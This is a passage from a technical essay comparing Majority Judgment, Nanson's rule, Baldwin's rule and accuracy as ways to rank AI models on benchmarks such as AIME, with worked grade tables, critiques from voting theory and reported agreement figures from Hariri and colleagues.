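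When the grades decided an outcome, the voters were mostly small groups of experts. Besides the Lyons Award and the Paris-Dauphine fellowships, Balinski and Laraki mention elections to the British Academy and the ranking of applicants for professorships in Montpellier. The Lyons ballots give some evidence of how voters behave when the result counts. Eighteen of the nineteen fellows gave the same grade to at least two nominees, and only two used both the highest and the lowest grade. Critics had predicted that voters would give only the highest and lowest grades, but nineteen colleagues choosing among five admired journalists had little reason to do so.

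## Objections to the median and the replies

In *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures*, Felsenthal (2010) checked 17 voting procedures against 14 known paradoxes. Majority Judgment was susceptible to ten of them, more than any other procedure. Nanson's rule was susceptible to eight, averaging the grades to seven, and the Borda count to six.

Felsenthal warns that such totals can mislead, because some paradoxes are special cases of others and some do far more harm. Four of the ten paradoxes involve going against a majority. In three more, voters can do worse by turning up or by filling in the whole ballot, and another is the failure of reinforcement. The remaining two, majority cycles and strategic voting, affect every procedure on his list.

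### Overruling almost every question

In the A, B, C example, A has a higher grade than C on six of the seven questions and 11 more correct trials in total. Majority Judgment still ranks C higher, because C's median grade is 6 and A's is 3. Felsenthal and Machover (2008) raised this kind of objection in *The Majority Judgement voting procedure*, a year after Balinski and Laraki proposed the rule. Laslier (2018), in *The strange "Majority Judgment"*, gives an extreme example with 101 voters who mark two candidates out of 20.

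| Voters | Marks for X | Marks for Y |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 11 |
| 50 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 |

Y wins because its median is 10 and X's is 9, even though 100 voters prefer X by nine marks each and only one voter prefers Y, by one mark.

An average can also rank a model below one that it beats on most questions, but only if that majority is small enough. With ten trials per question, a model that is ahead on more than ten elevenths of the questions always has the higher accuracy, because it leads by at least one correct trial on each of those and trails by at most ten on each of the others. With the median, a model can be ahead on all but one question and still rank lower, however long the benchmark is.

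Balinski and Laraki (2020) reply in *Majority Judgment vs. Approval Voting* that majority comparisons are themselves unreliable, and they count it as a good property of their rule that it doesn't always elect the Condorcet winner. They base this on what they call the domination paradox, in which a majority prefers one candidate even though the other candidate's grades dominate. One candidate's grades dominate another's if, with both sets sorted from highest to lowest, the first candidate's grade is at least as high in every position and higher in at least one. Suppose X gets 2, 5 and 9 on three questions and Y gets 3, 6 and 1. Y is ahead on two of the three, but X's sorted grades of 9, 5 and 2 dominate Y's 6, 3 and 1.

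Balinski and Laraki take their real-world example from the national poll of April 2012, in which Hollande's grades dominated Nicolas Sarkozy's. They show that ballots with exactly the same grades for each man could have had 60% of voters preferring Sarkozy and 26% preferring Hollande. But they constructed those ballots, and Hollande won the actual election with 51.6%.

The domination paradox is a good reason not to treat every pairwise majority as correct, but it doesn't justify ranking C above A. Sorted from highest to lowest, A's grades are 9, 9, 9, 3, 3, 3, 2 and C's are 6, 6, 6, 6, 1, 1, 1. A is higher in six of the seven positions, and C is higher only in the middle one. Averages also rank a model above any model it dominates, so the paradox is no reason to prefer a median to an average.

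The case for the median over the average depends on voters who exaggerate and on grades with no fixed distances between them. Neither condition holds for trial counts. *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) adapts Balinski and Laraki's axioms to the choice between scientific theories, where criteria take the place of voters, as questions do here. It recommends a different approach if all the criteria can be measured on a ratio scale, which has a true zero and equal units. The number of correct trials is such a scale.

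Balinski and Laraki make a more specific argument for the median from polarised pairs. Two candidates are polarised if no voter grades both of them higher than another voter does. They prove that, among grading rules that treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, rank each pair independently of the other candidates and never produce cycles, only the majority gauge agrees with majority rule on every polarised pair, leaving ties aside.

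Such rules ignore which voter gave which grade, so we can rearrange a model's grades without changing the result. This lets us make the pair polarised, which for A and C means matching A's best grades with C's worst.

| Model | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

C is now ahead in four of the seven columns, so C has to rank first. Majority Judgment ranks the two models as a majority vote would if the questions disagreed about them as sharply as their grades allow.

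That may suit an electorate divided between left and right, where voters are also most tempted to exaggerate. Even there the pattern holds only partly, since Balinski and Laraki found that 47% of voters in the 2012 poll were polarised on Hollande and Sarkozy. Benchmark questions probably fit the pattern worse, because a question that is hard for one model is often hard for the others too.

### How realistic the examples are

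Balinski (2018), in *Réponse à des Critiques du Jugement Majoritaire*, answers Laslier point by point and dismisses his examples as toys. In the 101-voter example, the middle voter could move X's median anywhere from 9 to 20 and Y's anywhere from 0 to 11. One voter can have this much effect only if both candidates' grades have a wide gap exactly at the median, and Balinski says no such gap has appeared in any trial of the rule with about a hundred voters or more.

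He makes a similar reply to an example based on the 2000 US presidential election.

| Share of voters | Gore | Nader | Bush |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| 3% | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 48% | 2 | 0 | 20 |

Ralph Nader wins with a median grade of 6, against 4 for Al Gore and 0 for George W. Bush, although 97% of the voters grade Gore above Nader. Balinski replies that real electorates never divide into three such uniform blocs. He adds that Nader would also beat Bush head to head on these grades, which he considers politically inconceivable.

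There is some evidence that serious conflicts are uncommon in elections. One candidate's grades dominated the other's in 34 of the 45 possible pairs in the 2012 poll, and in 50 of 66 in the Orsay trial. Majority Judgment and an average must order each of those pairs the same way.

But the reply doesn't carry over easily to benchmarks. Many have far fewer than a hundred questions, and a model may solve some of them nearly every time and others hardly ever. If it solves about half, its median falls in the gap between its low and high grades. A has no grades between 3 and 9, and C has none between 1 and 6. An evaluator can check the grade table for gaps like these at the median, and it seems unwise to assume there are none.

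### Does the median neglect half the voters?

Laslier attributes these results to how the rule uses information. The philosopher John Rawls proposed judging a policy by how it treats the person it leaves worst off. According to Laslier, choosing the best median applies this test to whichever half of the voters is easiest to satisfy and neglects the other half. For C, the neglected questions are the three on which it scored 1.

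Balinski replies that the median is also the highest grade left after setting aside the top half, so by Laslier's reasoning the rule would neglect everybody. He adds that any voter can change the median by arriving, leaving or changing a grade. The rule doesn't exclude anyone in advance, as Balinski says, but Laslier's account still correctly describes how C wins.

Two parts of Laslier's objection matter little for a leaderboard. The first is about democracy, which he defines as the participation of everyone, but a leaderboard's voters are questions, which have no right to participate. The second imagines voters spread along a left-right line from 0 to 1, with 51% of them in the right half. A candidate at about 0.51 beats any other position head to head, but a candidate at about 0.75, in the middle of the right-wing voters, has the best median. Balinski finds this model too simple and welcomes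 a rule that lets candidates compete from a wider range of positions.

The loss of information matters whoever the voters are, and Laslier says that his objections hold even if the grades are objective data. An evaluator might accept that loss for a particular purpose, such as counting the questions a model gets right more often than not, where C has four and A has three. For most other purposes, A's 11 extra correct trials and its lead on six questions are hard to ignore.

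### Losing the lead by doing better on a new question

Suppose model P has grades of 2, 5 and 9 on three questions and model Q has 4, 4 and 10. P leads with a median of 5 to Q's 4. The evaluator then adds a question on which P scores 1 and Q scores 0. The lower medians become 2 for P and 4 for Q, so Q takes the lead because of a question on which P did better.

Both new grades are below the old medians, so each median moves down one place in the sorted list. P's median falls to 2, while Q's stays at 4 because Q has a second 4. The new question therefore helps Q under Majority Judgment, even though it cuts Q's accuracy lead from 18–16 to 18–17 in correct trials.

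This violates participation. It also violates reinforcement, because P comes first on the three-question benchmark and on the new question alone, but Q comes first when the two are combined. A model's median on a combined benchmark always lies between its medians on the two parts. P's combined median must therefore be between 1 and 5, and Q's between 0 and 4. Because these ranges overlap, either model can have the higher median.

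Nanson's and Baldwin's rules also fail both conditions, but only with three or more models. With two models they follow the pairwise count, and a question that favours P can't reduce P's count relative to Q's.

Laslier illustrates the problem with friends choosing a restaurant. Nine of them give restaurant A a median of Quite Good and restaurant B a median of Acceptable, so they choose A. Two more friends arrive and grade A Excellent and B Very Good. A's median stays at Quite Good, but B's rises to Good, a higher grade, so the group now has to go to B.

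Balinski sees no paradox from the group's point of view, because two new opinions have changed what the majority thinks. He also notes that the latecomers saw little difference between the restaurants. If they had graded A at least Good and B no better than Acceptable, A would have stayed ahead. More generally, when the medians differ, a question that favours the leader can make it lose the lead only if the new grades are both above or both below their models' medians. This limits the problem but doesn't remove it, since an easy or a hard question will often produce such a pair of grades.

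In their 2020 article, Balinski and Laraki call the no-show paradox "as a practical matter impossible" under their rule. They again argue that the paradox requires a gap at the median, which large electorates don't have. P has such a gap, between 2 and 5, and these gaps are much more likely with only a few dozen questions.

Balinski also notes that every rule that always elects Condorcet winners is sometimes subject to the paradox. This is a fair defence of Nanson's and Baldwin's rules, but not of Majority Judgment, which is subject to the paradox even though it does not always elect Condorcet winners.

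A stronger reply is that the paradox can't happen with only three grades, as Balinski and Laraki proved. Two trials per question give exactly three grades, 0, 1 and 2. With ten trials, an evaluator could group the counts into low (0 to 3), middle (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). P would then have one low, one middle and one high grade, and Q would have two middles and one high, so Q would lead both before and after the new question. The drawback is a coarser table in which many more models share a median.

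Instead of full reinforcement, Balinski and Laraki offer a weaker guarantee that a candidate with the same median in two electorates keeps that median when they combine. They argue that two electorates don't really agree if one finds X excellent and Y good while the other finds X acceptable and Y poor. P's medians of 5 and 1 fit this description. But an evaluator who has seen P win on both parts will want to know which model is better overall, and the difference in medians between the parts doesn't explain why the answer should be Q. Their own book proves that, under fairly mild further conditions, only methods that add up points satisfy full reinforcement.

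*Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections* (2023) objects to the no-show paradox because it might discourage people from voting. That reason does not apply to questions, which do not choose whether to take part, but the reversal itself is just as odd when nobody causes it deliberately. Evaluators also add questions and combine benchmarks, and a developer could have a reason to want a question removed even though its own model did best on it.

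### Questions on which all models do equally well

Suppose that, instead of the question that favoured P, the evaluator adds two questions that both models solve ten times out of ten. P's grades become 2, 5, 9, 10, 10 and Q's become 4, 4, 10, 10, 10. The medians are 9 and 10, so Q leads again, although neither new question distinguishes the models.

The effect on A, B and C is larger.

| Questions added to the original seven | Median of A | Median of B | Median of C | Order |
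|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 6 | C, B, A |
| Two that every model always solves | 9 | 5 | 6 | A, C, B |
| Two that no model ever solves | 3 | 4 | 1 | B, A, C |

Each model comes first in one of the three rows. The other rules in this comparison give the same order in every row, for reasons that are easy to check. When all models have the same grade on a question:

- Every model gains the same number of correct trials, so the accuracy order stays the same.
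- Every model ties with each of its q − 1 rivals and gains (q − 1)/2 Borda points, so the Borda order stays the same.
- The average Borda score also rises by (q − 1)/2, from M(q − 1)/2 to (M + 1)(q − 1)/2. Every model stays the same distance from the average in every round, so Nanson's and Baldwin's rules remove the same models as before.

The two easy questions move the middle of the list upwards, so Majority Judgment compares the models by the fifth-lowest of their original seven grades instead of the fourth-lowest. The two impossible questions move it down to the third-lowest. The mix of easy and hard questions therefore determines which of each model's grades is compared. If every model gets a 10 on more than half the questions, all the medians are 10 and the tie-break determines the whole ranking.

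The median lacks a property economists call separability, which requires that people who are indifferent between two options not affect the choice between them. Laslier illustrates this with the restaurant example, in which the group must go to B if the two latecomers grade both restaurants Excellent, but to A if they grade both Acceptable. He also cites theorems showing that, with three or more options, separability leads either to adding up numerical values or, at the extreme, to Rawls's rule of looking at the worst-off person, neither of which a median does.

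Balinski considers separability a bad property. He argues that a voter who finds both candidates excellent holds a different opinion from one who finds both inadequate, and that a voting method should take the difference into account. He also objects to borrowing the idea from welfare economics, because a grade measures a candidate's merit, not how satisfied the voter will be with the result.

Balinski's reply makes sense for the final grade. A model that solves two more questions every time has a better record, so its median should be allowed to rise. It's much harder to see why the models' order should change when they all improve by the same amount. The distinction between merit and satisfaction doesn't explain this either, since the A, B, C table contains only counts of correct answers.

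One could defend the rule if the benchmark were a faithful sample of some real workload. Easy questions would then belong in the sample, and the median would describe performance on a typical task. Usually, though, the designer at least partly chooses the mix of difficulties. An evaluator who keeps old questions that every model now solves could change the winner without learning anything new about the models. This objection seems the most serious one for a leaderboard, and it doesn't depend on the voters being people.

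### Smoother ways to break a tie

When models share a median, a single trial can change their order abruptly, because the majority gauge in effect scores a model p if it has a plus and −q if it has a minus.

Suppose model X has eleven grades, with five above 5, two equal to 5 and four below. Its score is +5/11. If one failed trial turns a 6 into a 5, X has four grades above 5 and four below, and its score falls to −4/11. A model Y with one grade above 5, nine equal to 5 and one below has a score of −1/11. One failed trial therefore moves X from well ahead of Y to well behind it.

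Fabre's *Tie-breaking the Highest Median* (2021) studies three alternatives. Fabre calls voters who grade a candidate above its median proponents and those who grade it below opponents. The shares of proponents and opponents are p and q, and m is the share of grades equal to the median.

- The typical judgment ranks tied candidates by p − q.
- The usual judgment divides that difference by the share of median grades, which gives (p − q)/(2m).
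- The central judgment compares proponents and opponents only with each other, which gives (p − q)/(2(p + q)).

The usual judgment is also known as graduated majority judgment, which Andrew Jennings proposed in 2010. Adding it to the median gives a complete score:

median + (p − q)/(2m).

When the median grade is 5, the formula treats all the grades of 5 as spread evenly between 4.5 and 5.5. The score is the point that leaves half of all the grades above it and half below. In the example, X's score falls from 5.25 to 5 when it loses the trial. Y's score is 5 throughout, so X drops into a tie with Y but not behind it. To break a remaining tie, one can merge the median grade with the grades on either side of it and apply the formula again.

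The vote for the 2009 Louis Lyons Award is a good test because the nominees in second and third place both had a median of 5.

| Tie-break | Second-placed nominee | Third-placed nominee | Who ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority gauge | −0.316 | −0.421 | Second-placed |
| Typical judgment | −0.211 | −0.105 | Third-placed |
| Usual judgment | −0.182 | −0.200 | Second-placed |
| Central judgment | −0.250 | −0.071 | Third-placed |

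Graduated majority judgment gives scores of 4.82 and 4.80, which keeps the original order by less than a fiftieth of a grade. The typical and central judgments reverse that order, in agreement with the average grade and the head-to-head vote. Because the choice of tie-break can change the ranking, an evaluator should make it before seeing the results.

The result is clearer in the Orsay precinct where the gauge put Royal ahead of Bayrou. Graduated majority judgment gives Royal Good plus 0.07 and Bayrou Good plus 0.17. The typical and central judgments also put Bayrou first, which matches the head-to-head result.

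Balinski and Laraki defend the gauge by arguing that when two candidates share a median grade, four groups of voters disagree with it, those above and those below it for each candidate, and the largest group should decide. In Orsay, that group was the 42.4% who wanted a higher grade for Royal. This gives the gauge a clear meaning, but when two of the groups are nearly equal, a few grades can change which one is larger and reverse the result. A smoother rule makes it less likely that a recount will change who wins an election, or that rerunning the trials will change which model wins a benchmark.

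Graduated majority judgment seems the best of these tie-breaks for trial counts, because the counts are evenly spaced and it is natural to interpolate linearly between them. *HighestMedianRules* (Fabre, 2020), an R package, implements the alternatives. However, these tie-breaks change the order only among models with the same median. Two easy questions would still move A's median from 3 to 9, and P would still lose its lead to Q.

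## How ties and single trials change the rules

Voters seldom rank two candidates equally, and many ballots don't allow it. On a benchmark, two models tie on a question whenever they solve it on the same number of trials. With one trial per question, every grade is 0 or 1. Twenty models make 190 pairs, and if s models solve a question, s(20 − s) pairs get different grades, which is at most 100. So at least 90 pairs tie on every question, and 171 tie when 19 models solve it. With so many ties, the way a rule scores them can change the ranking.

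### One trial per question

Suppose N = 1, q models remain, and s of them solve a question. Each solver beats the q − s models that failed and ties with the other s − 1 solvers. A model that failed beats nobody and ties with the other q − s − 1 that failed. Counting a tie as half a point, as in all the examples so far:

- a right answer earns (q − s) + (s − 1)/2 points
- a wrong answer earns (q − s − 1)/2 points

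The difference is q/2, which doesn't depend on s. With 20 models, a question that only two solve gives 18.5 points for a right answer and 8.5 for a wrong one. A question that 18 solve gives 10.5 and 0.5. The difference is ten points in both cases.

A model's Borda score is therefore q/2 times its number of right answers, plus a constant that is the same for every model, so Borda scores rank the models in order of accuracy. Removing a model doesn't change the other models' answers, so this holds in every round, and Baldwin's rule reproduces the accuracy order, including its ties.

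Under Nanson's rule, the difference between a model's Borda score and the average Borda score is q/2 times the difference between its number of right answers and the mean number. The rule therefore removes every model at or below average accuracy, recalculates the average, and repeats. Suppose eight models answer 18, 16, 15, 12, 9, 8, 5 and 5 of 20 questions correctly.

| Round | Right answers of the models left | Average | Drop out |
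|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18, 16, 15, 12, 9, 8, 5, 5 | 11 | 9, 8, 5, 5 |
| 2 | 18, 16, 15, 12 | 15.25 | 15, 12 |
| 3 | 18, 16 | 17 | 16 |

Nanson's rule never reverses the accuracy order, but it can tie models with different accuracy. Here it ranks the model with 16 right answers above the one with 15, but ties the models with 9 and 5. The tiers also depend on which other models are ranked. If two models that get every question wrong are added, the first average falls to 8.8. The model with 16 right answers then ties with the one that has 15, the model with 12 ties with the one that has 9, and the other five share last place.

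Voting theory has an equivalent result. *Scoring rules on dichotomous preferences* (Vorsatz, 2006) shows that the Borda count coincides with approval voting when every voter only divides the candidates into two classes. A question with one trial is in effect a voter who approves the models that solve it, so a model's number of approvals is its number of right answers.

Cycles also disappear at N = 1, when each question has only one trial, because a majority vote among trials always follows accuracy, as shown earlier.

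### Majority Judgment with two grades

Majority Judgment also reduces to counting right answers. A model with c right answers out of M has a sorted list of M − c zeros followed by c ones. If X has more right answers than Y, the ones start earlier in X's list, so X's grade is at least as high as Y's in every position and higher in some.

The majority value orders the grades in each list from the middle outwards. Both lists have M grades, so the positions come in the same order for both models. At the first position where the lists differ, X must have the 1, so X ranks higher. If the two models have the same number of right answers, their lists are identical and the models tie.

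The majority gauge gives the same order. A model that is right on more than half the questions has a median of 1 and no grades above it, so the gauge uses only its share of wrong answers. Any other model has a median of 0 and no grades below it, so the gauge uses only its share of right answers. Of the smoother tie-breaks, the central judgment is a poor choice here because it depends only on the ratio between the shares of grades above and below the median, and one of those shares is always zero. It would tie a model that is right on 51% of the questions with one that is right on 99%.

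Therefore, if an evaluator runs each model only once, none of these rules adds information beyond accuracy. In single-trial tests by Hariri and colleagues, Baldwin's rule and Majority Judgment agreed with the reference ranking exactly as well as accuracy did. The rules are also as noisy as accuracy. In the same data, the model LIMO-v2 solved between 14 and 22 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a US mathematics contest, depending on the run.

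### Giving tied models the worst place

These results for the two elimination rules depend on averaging tied places. For both rules, Scorio can instead give all tied models the worst of the places they occupy. The s models that solve a question then share place s, and each earns q − s points, one for every model below it. The models that fail share last place and get no points.

A right answer is then worth q − s points, the number of models that failed the question. With 20 models, that is 18 points on a question that two of them solve and 2 points on one that 18 solve. Giving tied models the best place instead would make a right answer worth s points more than a wrong one, where s is the number of models that solved the question, so easy questions would count most. Averaging the tied places is neutral because it makes the difference q/2 on every question, halfway between q − s and s.

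A small table with three new models and one trial per question shows the effect.

| Question | X | Y | Z | Worth of a right answer, places averaged | Worth of a right answer, worst place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | right | right | wrong | 1.5 | 1 |
| Q2 | right | right | wrong | 1.5 | 1 |
| Q3 | right | wrong | right | 1.5 | 1 |
| Q4 | wrong | wrong | right | 1.5 | 2 |

The first-round scores are as follows.

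| | X | Y | Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.33 |
| Borda score, places averaged | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Borda score, worst place | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.67 |

If tied models get the average of their places, both elimination rules remove Y and Z together. X finishes first and the other two tie, as they do on accuracy. If tied models get the worst of their places, both rules remove only Y. X then beats Z by 2 to 1, and the order is X, Z, Y. Z finishes above Y because only Z solved Q4. A single Borda count with worst places would tie Z with X, although X has one more right answer.

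This way of rewarding hard questions breaks the main guarantee of both rules. Suppose ten questions divide three models as follows.

| Questions | Solved by | Worth of a right answer, worst place |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Y only | 2 |
| 2 | Z only | 2 |
| 3 | X and Y | 1 |
| 3 | X and Z | 1 |

X has six right answers, and Y and Z have five each. Against each of them, X wins on three questions, loses on two and ties on five, so it is the Condorcet winner. But X scores 6 while Y and Z score 7 each, so Nanson's and Baldwin's rules both remove X first and rank the best model last.

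The proof that a Condorcet winner survives assumes that every pair of models shares M points. When ties earn nothing, a pair shares only one point for each question that separates the two models. Y and Z never tie, so they share ten points. X loses because it ties more often and so shares only five points with each of them.

An evaluator who wants hard questions to count for more can weight them explicitly, which is quite different from weighting them implicitly. Scorio's *Ranking API* documents a method that weights each question by the inverse of its solve rate, with rates limited to between 1% and 99%. With 20 models, a question that 2 of them solve gets 5 times the weight of one that 10 solve and 9.5 times the weight of one that 19 solve.

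- With worst places, right answers are worth 18, 10 and 1 points, so the main effect is to discount easy questions.
- With inverse solve rates, the weights are in the proportions 10, 2 and 1.05, so the main effect is to boost the hardest questions.

Under either scheme, a question's weight depends on which models the evaluator happened to include.

Ignoring ties can change the ranking under other methods too. Hariri and colleagues give a single-trial example in which models A, B and C answer 6, 5 and 2 of eight questions correctly. The Bradley–Terry method, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses, ranks B first when ties are left out. B beat C by 3 to 0, while A beat C by 6 to 2. If each tie counted as half a win, B's result against C would be 5.5 to 2.5, A's would still be 6 to 2, and A would have the better record.

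### What more trials bring back

With several trials per question, the rules can disagree with accuracy again. If each grade out of ten in the original A, B, C table matches the model's true success rate, a single run through the seven questions would give A 3.8 right answers on average, B 2.9 and C 2.7. All three rules would follow the accuracy order of that run, which would favour A on average. With ten trials, Nanson's and Baldwin's rules put B first and Majority Judgment puts C first. Extra trials therefore change what the rules measure, as well as making the ranking more precise.

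Under the elimination rules, the number of trials affects how many points a model gains from one more correct trial. A model that improves from 8 to 9 on a question gains half a point for each rival on 8, because a tie becomes a win, and half a point for each rival on 9, because a loss becomes a tie. With one trial, every rival has either a 0 or a 1, so moving from 0 to 1 always gains (q − 1)/2 points. With ten trials, the gain depends on how many rivals have the old or new grade. If ten rivals have an 8 and five have a 9, moving from 8 to 9 gains 7.5 points. If no rival has a 3 or a 4, moving from 3 to 4 gains no points.

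This gives the most weight to small differences where the models are bunched together, which is also where chance is most likely to decide their order. A 9 against an 8 still counts as a full win. If one model's true success rate on a question is 90% and another's is 80%, then over ten trials the better model gets the higher grade 62% of the time, ties 21% of the time, and gets the lower grade 16% of the time. More trials help when the models really differ. With 80 trials, the better model gets the higher grade about 95% of the time and the lower grade about 3% of the time.

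When the models are equally good, more trials make the pairwise count noisier. Suppose two models both have an 85% chance of solving each of 30 questions on any given trial. The last two columns give standard deviations, which show the typical size of a gap due to chance alone.

| Trials per question | Questions with different grades | Lead in questions won | Gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 2.8 | 9.2 points |
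| 10 | 75% | 4.7 | 2.9 points |
| 80 | 91% | 5.2 | 1.0 point |

Extra trials shrink the accuracy gap towards its true value of zero. They also break almost every tie, and each broken tie gives a full win to one of the models at random. Real models are rarely this evenly matched on every question, but close competitors will be nearly so on many.

Exact ties between equally good models are hard for any method to recover. Hariri, Hinczewski and Chaudhary (2026), in *Scorio.jl*, simulated 11 systems on 500 tasks and gave two of them the same ability. None of the seven methods they report, which include average accuracy, tied the two, even with 32 trials per task. The seven did not include Nanson's rule, Baldwin's rule or Majority Judgment.

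Counting a win only when the gap is large enough can reduce the noise. Scorio has an optional test of this kind for final scores. It divides the gap between two neighbouring scores by their combined standard error and, at the default 95% confidence, ties them if the result is below about 1.64. An evaluator could use the same test within each question. With ten trials, 9 against 8 gives 0.63 and would be a tie, while 9 against 6 gives 1.65 and would barely count as a win.

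If such ties earn half a point each, every pair of models still splits one point on each question, so the guarantee for Condorcet winners would hold, with wins defined by the stricter test. The drawback is that this test ignores small leads, which can add up to strong evidence. A model that scores 9 on all 30 questions would tie on every question with a model that scores 8 on all of them, although a lead of 270 correct trials to 240 is very unlikely to be luck.

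### When most grades are at the extremes

Extra trials add little information on questions that a model always or never solves. If every grade is 0 or N, the proof for two grades still applies, so Majority Judgment ranks the models by accuracy. It behaves more strangely when most grades are 0 or N but a few fall in between.

Suppose models D and E take nine questions with ten trials each. On four of the questions, D scores 9, 1, 1 and 1, while E scores 8 on each. On each of the other five, the two models get the same grade.

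| The other five questions | Median of both models | First grades that differ | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models always solve them | 10 | D 9, E 8 | D, E |
| Neither model ever solves them | 0 | D 1, E 8 | E, D |

When the five questions are easy, the median is among the 10s, and the tie-break ends up comparing the models' best remaining grades. When they are impossible, the median is among the 0s, and the tie-break ends up comparing the worst remaining grades. Accuracy and both elimination rules rank E first in either case, because E has 32 correct trials to D's 12 on the four questions that separate them and does better on three of the four.

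The majority gauge ties D and E in both rows, because each has four grades on the same side of the median. The gauge ranks models with a median of 10 by the number of questions they solved on every trial, and models with a median of 0 by the number they solved at least once. Either measure could be sensible, but which one applies depends on the difficulty of the benchmark.

### What the code has to settle

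Anyone who programs these rules has to make several choices that a short description leaves open. Scorio makes them as follows.

| Choice | Scorio's treatment |
|---|---|
| Models tied on a question, under Nanson's and Baldwin's rules | Averages their places unless the user chooses otherwise |
| A model exactly at the average, under Nanson's rule | Keeps it, so this is the strict version |
| Several models tied for last, under Baldwin's rule | Removes them all |
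| All remaining models level | Stops and ties them |

The first choice needs the most care. Both elimination functions pass the user's setting straight to a ranking function in SciPy, a scientific computing library. Besides the average and the worst place, that function can give tied models the best place or order them by their position in the data. With the last setting, the model in the earlier row would win every tie, so reordering the rows could change the leaderboard. Scorio's plain Borda function always averages tied places, so comparing it with Baldwin's rule under worst places changes both the rule and the treatment of ties.

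The elimination functions score each model by the number of rounds it survived, and Scorio then converts the scores into places in one of four ways, which differ in how they treat ties. In the earlier example, all the questions rank 20 models in the same order, and the strict version of Nanson's rule leaves ten of them tied at the bottom. Those ten come 11th by default. Under the other settings they come 20th, 15.5th or, if tied models use up only one place, 6th. Kendall's tau-b, a measure of agreement between two rankings, is the same for all four settings because it depends only on which models are above, below or level with each other, but a model's average place across several benchmarks would change.

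Scorio also accepts a plain table of right and wrong answers, which it treats as one trial per question. Baldwin's rule and Majority Judgment run on such a table, but they rank the models in the same order as accuracy does. Their rankings can differ from the accuracy order only if the user supplies the separate trials as zeros and ones. A user who has kept only the counts can list the zeros and ones in any order, because the voting functions start by adding them up.

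## What the rules did on real benchmarks

The most direct evidence of how the three rules behave on real benchmarks comes from Hariri and colleagues, who applied them to four mathematics contests of 30 questions each: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, the February 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) and the 2025 Brown University Math Olympiad (BrUMO). The grade table covers 18 open-weight reasoning models with roughly 1 to 32 billion parameters. It has 20 rows because OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b appears three times, at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

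Every model attempted every question 80 times, so grades ran from 0 to 80. The experiment took 192,000 attempts, nearly 3 billion tokens and 7,445 GPU hours. Hariri and colleagues then ranked the models with 72 methods, once for each contest and once for all 120 questions together. Nanson's rule and Baldwin's rule each appear twice among the 72, once giving tied models the average of their places and once giving them the worst of those places. The study used the strict version of Nanson's rule.

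### Accuracy as the reference

No answer key exists for a ranking, so Hariri and colleagues compared the 72 methods with accuracy over all 80 trials. Accuracy estimates the chance that a model solves a random question from the benchmark, which is easy to understand and act on. It requires no theory of how one model beats another, and it becomes more stable as trials accumulate.

They also show that accuracy is close to a consensus. They averaged each method's agreement with the other 71, and accuracy had the highest average on AIME 2025, on HMMT and on the pooled questions. On the other two contests, it was within 0.0005 of the highest.

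That is weaker support than it seems, because many of the 72 methods compare models trial by trial and count a tie as half a win. As shown earlier, such comparisons depend only on differences in accuracy. On AIME 2025, 19 methods reproduced the accuracy order exactly, but more than half of the 19 start from win rates or margins of this kind, so they could hardly have produced a different order.

The three voting rules can differ from accuracy because they first combine the trials on each question. The choice of reference therefore favours rules that resemble accuracy. A low figure shows that a rule differs from accuracy, which is a fault only if accuracy is the right target.

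### Agreement after 80 trials

Hariri and colleagues measure agreement with Kendall's tau-b, which looks at each of the 190 pairs of models. Let C be the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. Let U₁ and U₂ be the number of pairs that each ranking separates at all, leaving out its ties. Then

tau-b = (C − D) / √(U₁ × U₂).

Identical rankings score 1 and opposite rankings score −1. When neither ranking has ties, the formula reduces to 1 − 2D/190, so each reversed pair lowers the score by about 0.01.

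Most methods produced rankings close to the accuracy ranking, with an average tau-b between 0.93 and 0.95 on the separate contests. None of the three voting rules ever matched the accuracy ranking exactly. Hariri and colleagues give individual figures only for methods that fell below 0.85, so "0.85+" in the table means at least 0.85 but less than 1.

| Rule | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | BrUMO 2025 | All 120 questions |
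|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanson, averaged places | 0.798 | 0.849 | about 0.82 | 0.85+ | 0.85+ |
| Nanson, worst place | 0.802 | 0.840 | 0.758 | 0.85+ | 0.843 |
| Baldwin, averaged places | 0.85+ | 0.85+ | 0.85+ | 0.85+ | 0.85+ |
| Baldwin, worst place | 0.85+ | 0.85+ | just under 0.85 | 0.85+ | 0.85+ |
| Majority Judgment | 0.842 | 0.779 | 0.85+ | 0.85+ | 0.85+ |

Majority Judgment put 15 of the 190 pairs of models in the opposite order from accuracy where its tau-b was 0.842, and 21 pairs where it was 0.779. These counts assume that there were no ties, which are very unlikely under this rule with 30 grades between 0 and 80.

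Some of those reversals may matter little. On AIME 2024, at least seven of the models had accuracies between 70% and 78%, and those seven alone make 21 pairs. Phi-4-reasoning-plus averaged 75.3% and gpt-oss-20b at medium effort averaged 75.5%. Their scores varied by about five percentage points from run to run, so even after 80 runs the 0.2-point gap has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and accuracy can't reliably order the two models either. The published figures don't show how many of the 15 reversals involved pairs this close and how many involved models that really differ.

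Majority Judgment may have done worst on AIME 2025 because a single question can move the median a long way when a model solves about half the questions. Average accuracy there was 53%, closer to 50% than in the other three contests. This doesn't fully explain the results, because Majority Judgment agreed with accuracy slightly better on BrUMO than on AIME 2024, even though average accuracy was closer to 50% on BrUMO (59%) than on AIME 2024 (62%).

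How ties were treated made little difference to Nanson's rule on the two AIME contests, but on HMMT, switching from averaged to worst places lowered the figure by about 0.06. HMMT was by far the hardest contest, with an average accuracy of 33%, so several models probably shared a grade of 0 on many questions. Giving tied models the worst place also gives less weight to questions that most models solve, as the single-trial examples showed. The method that weights each question by the inverse of its solve rate had one of its lowest scores, 0.811, on HMMT.

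### Why ties hold Nanson's rule down

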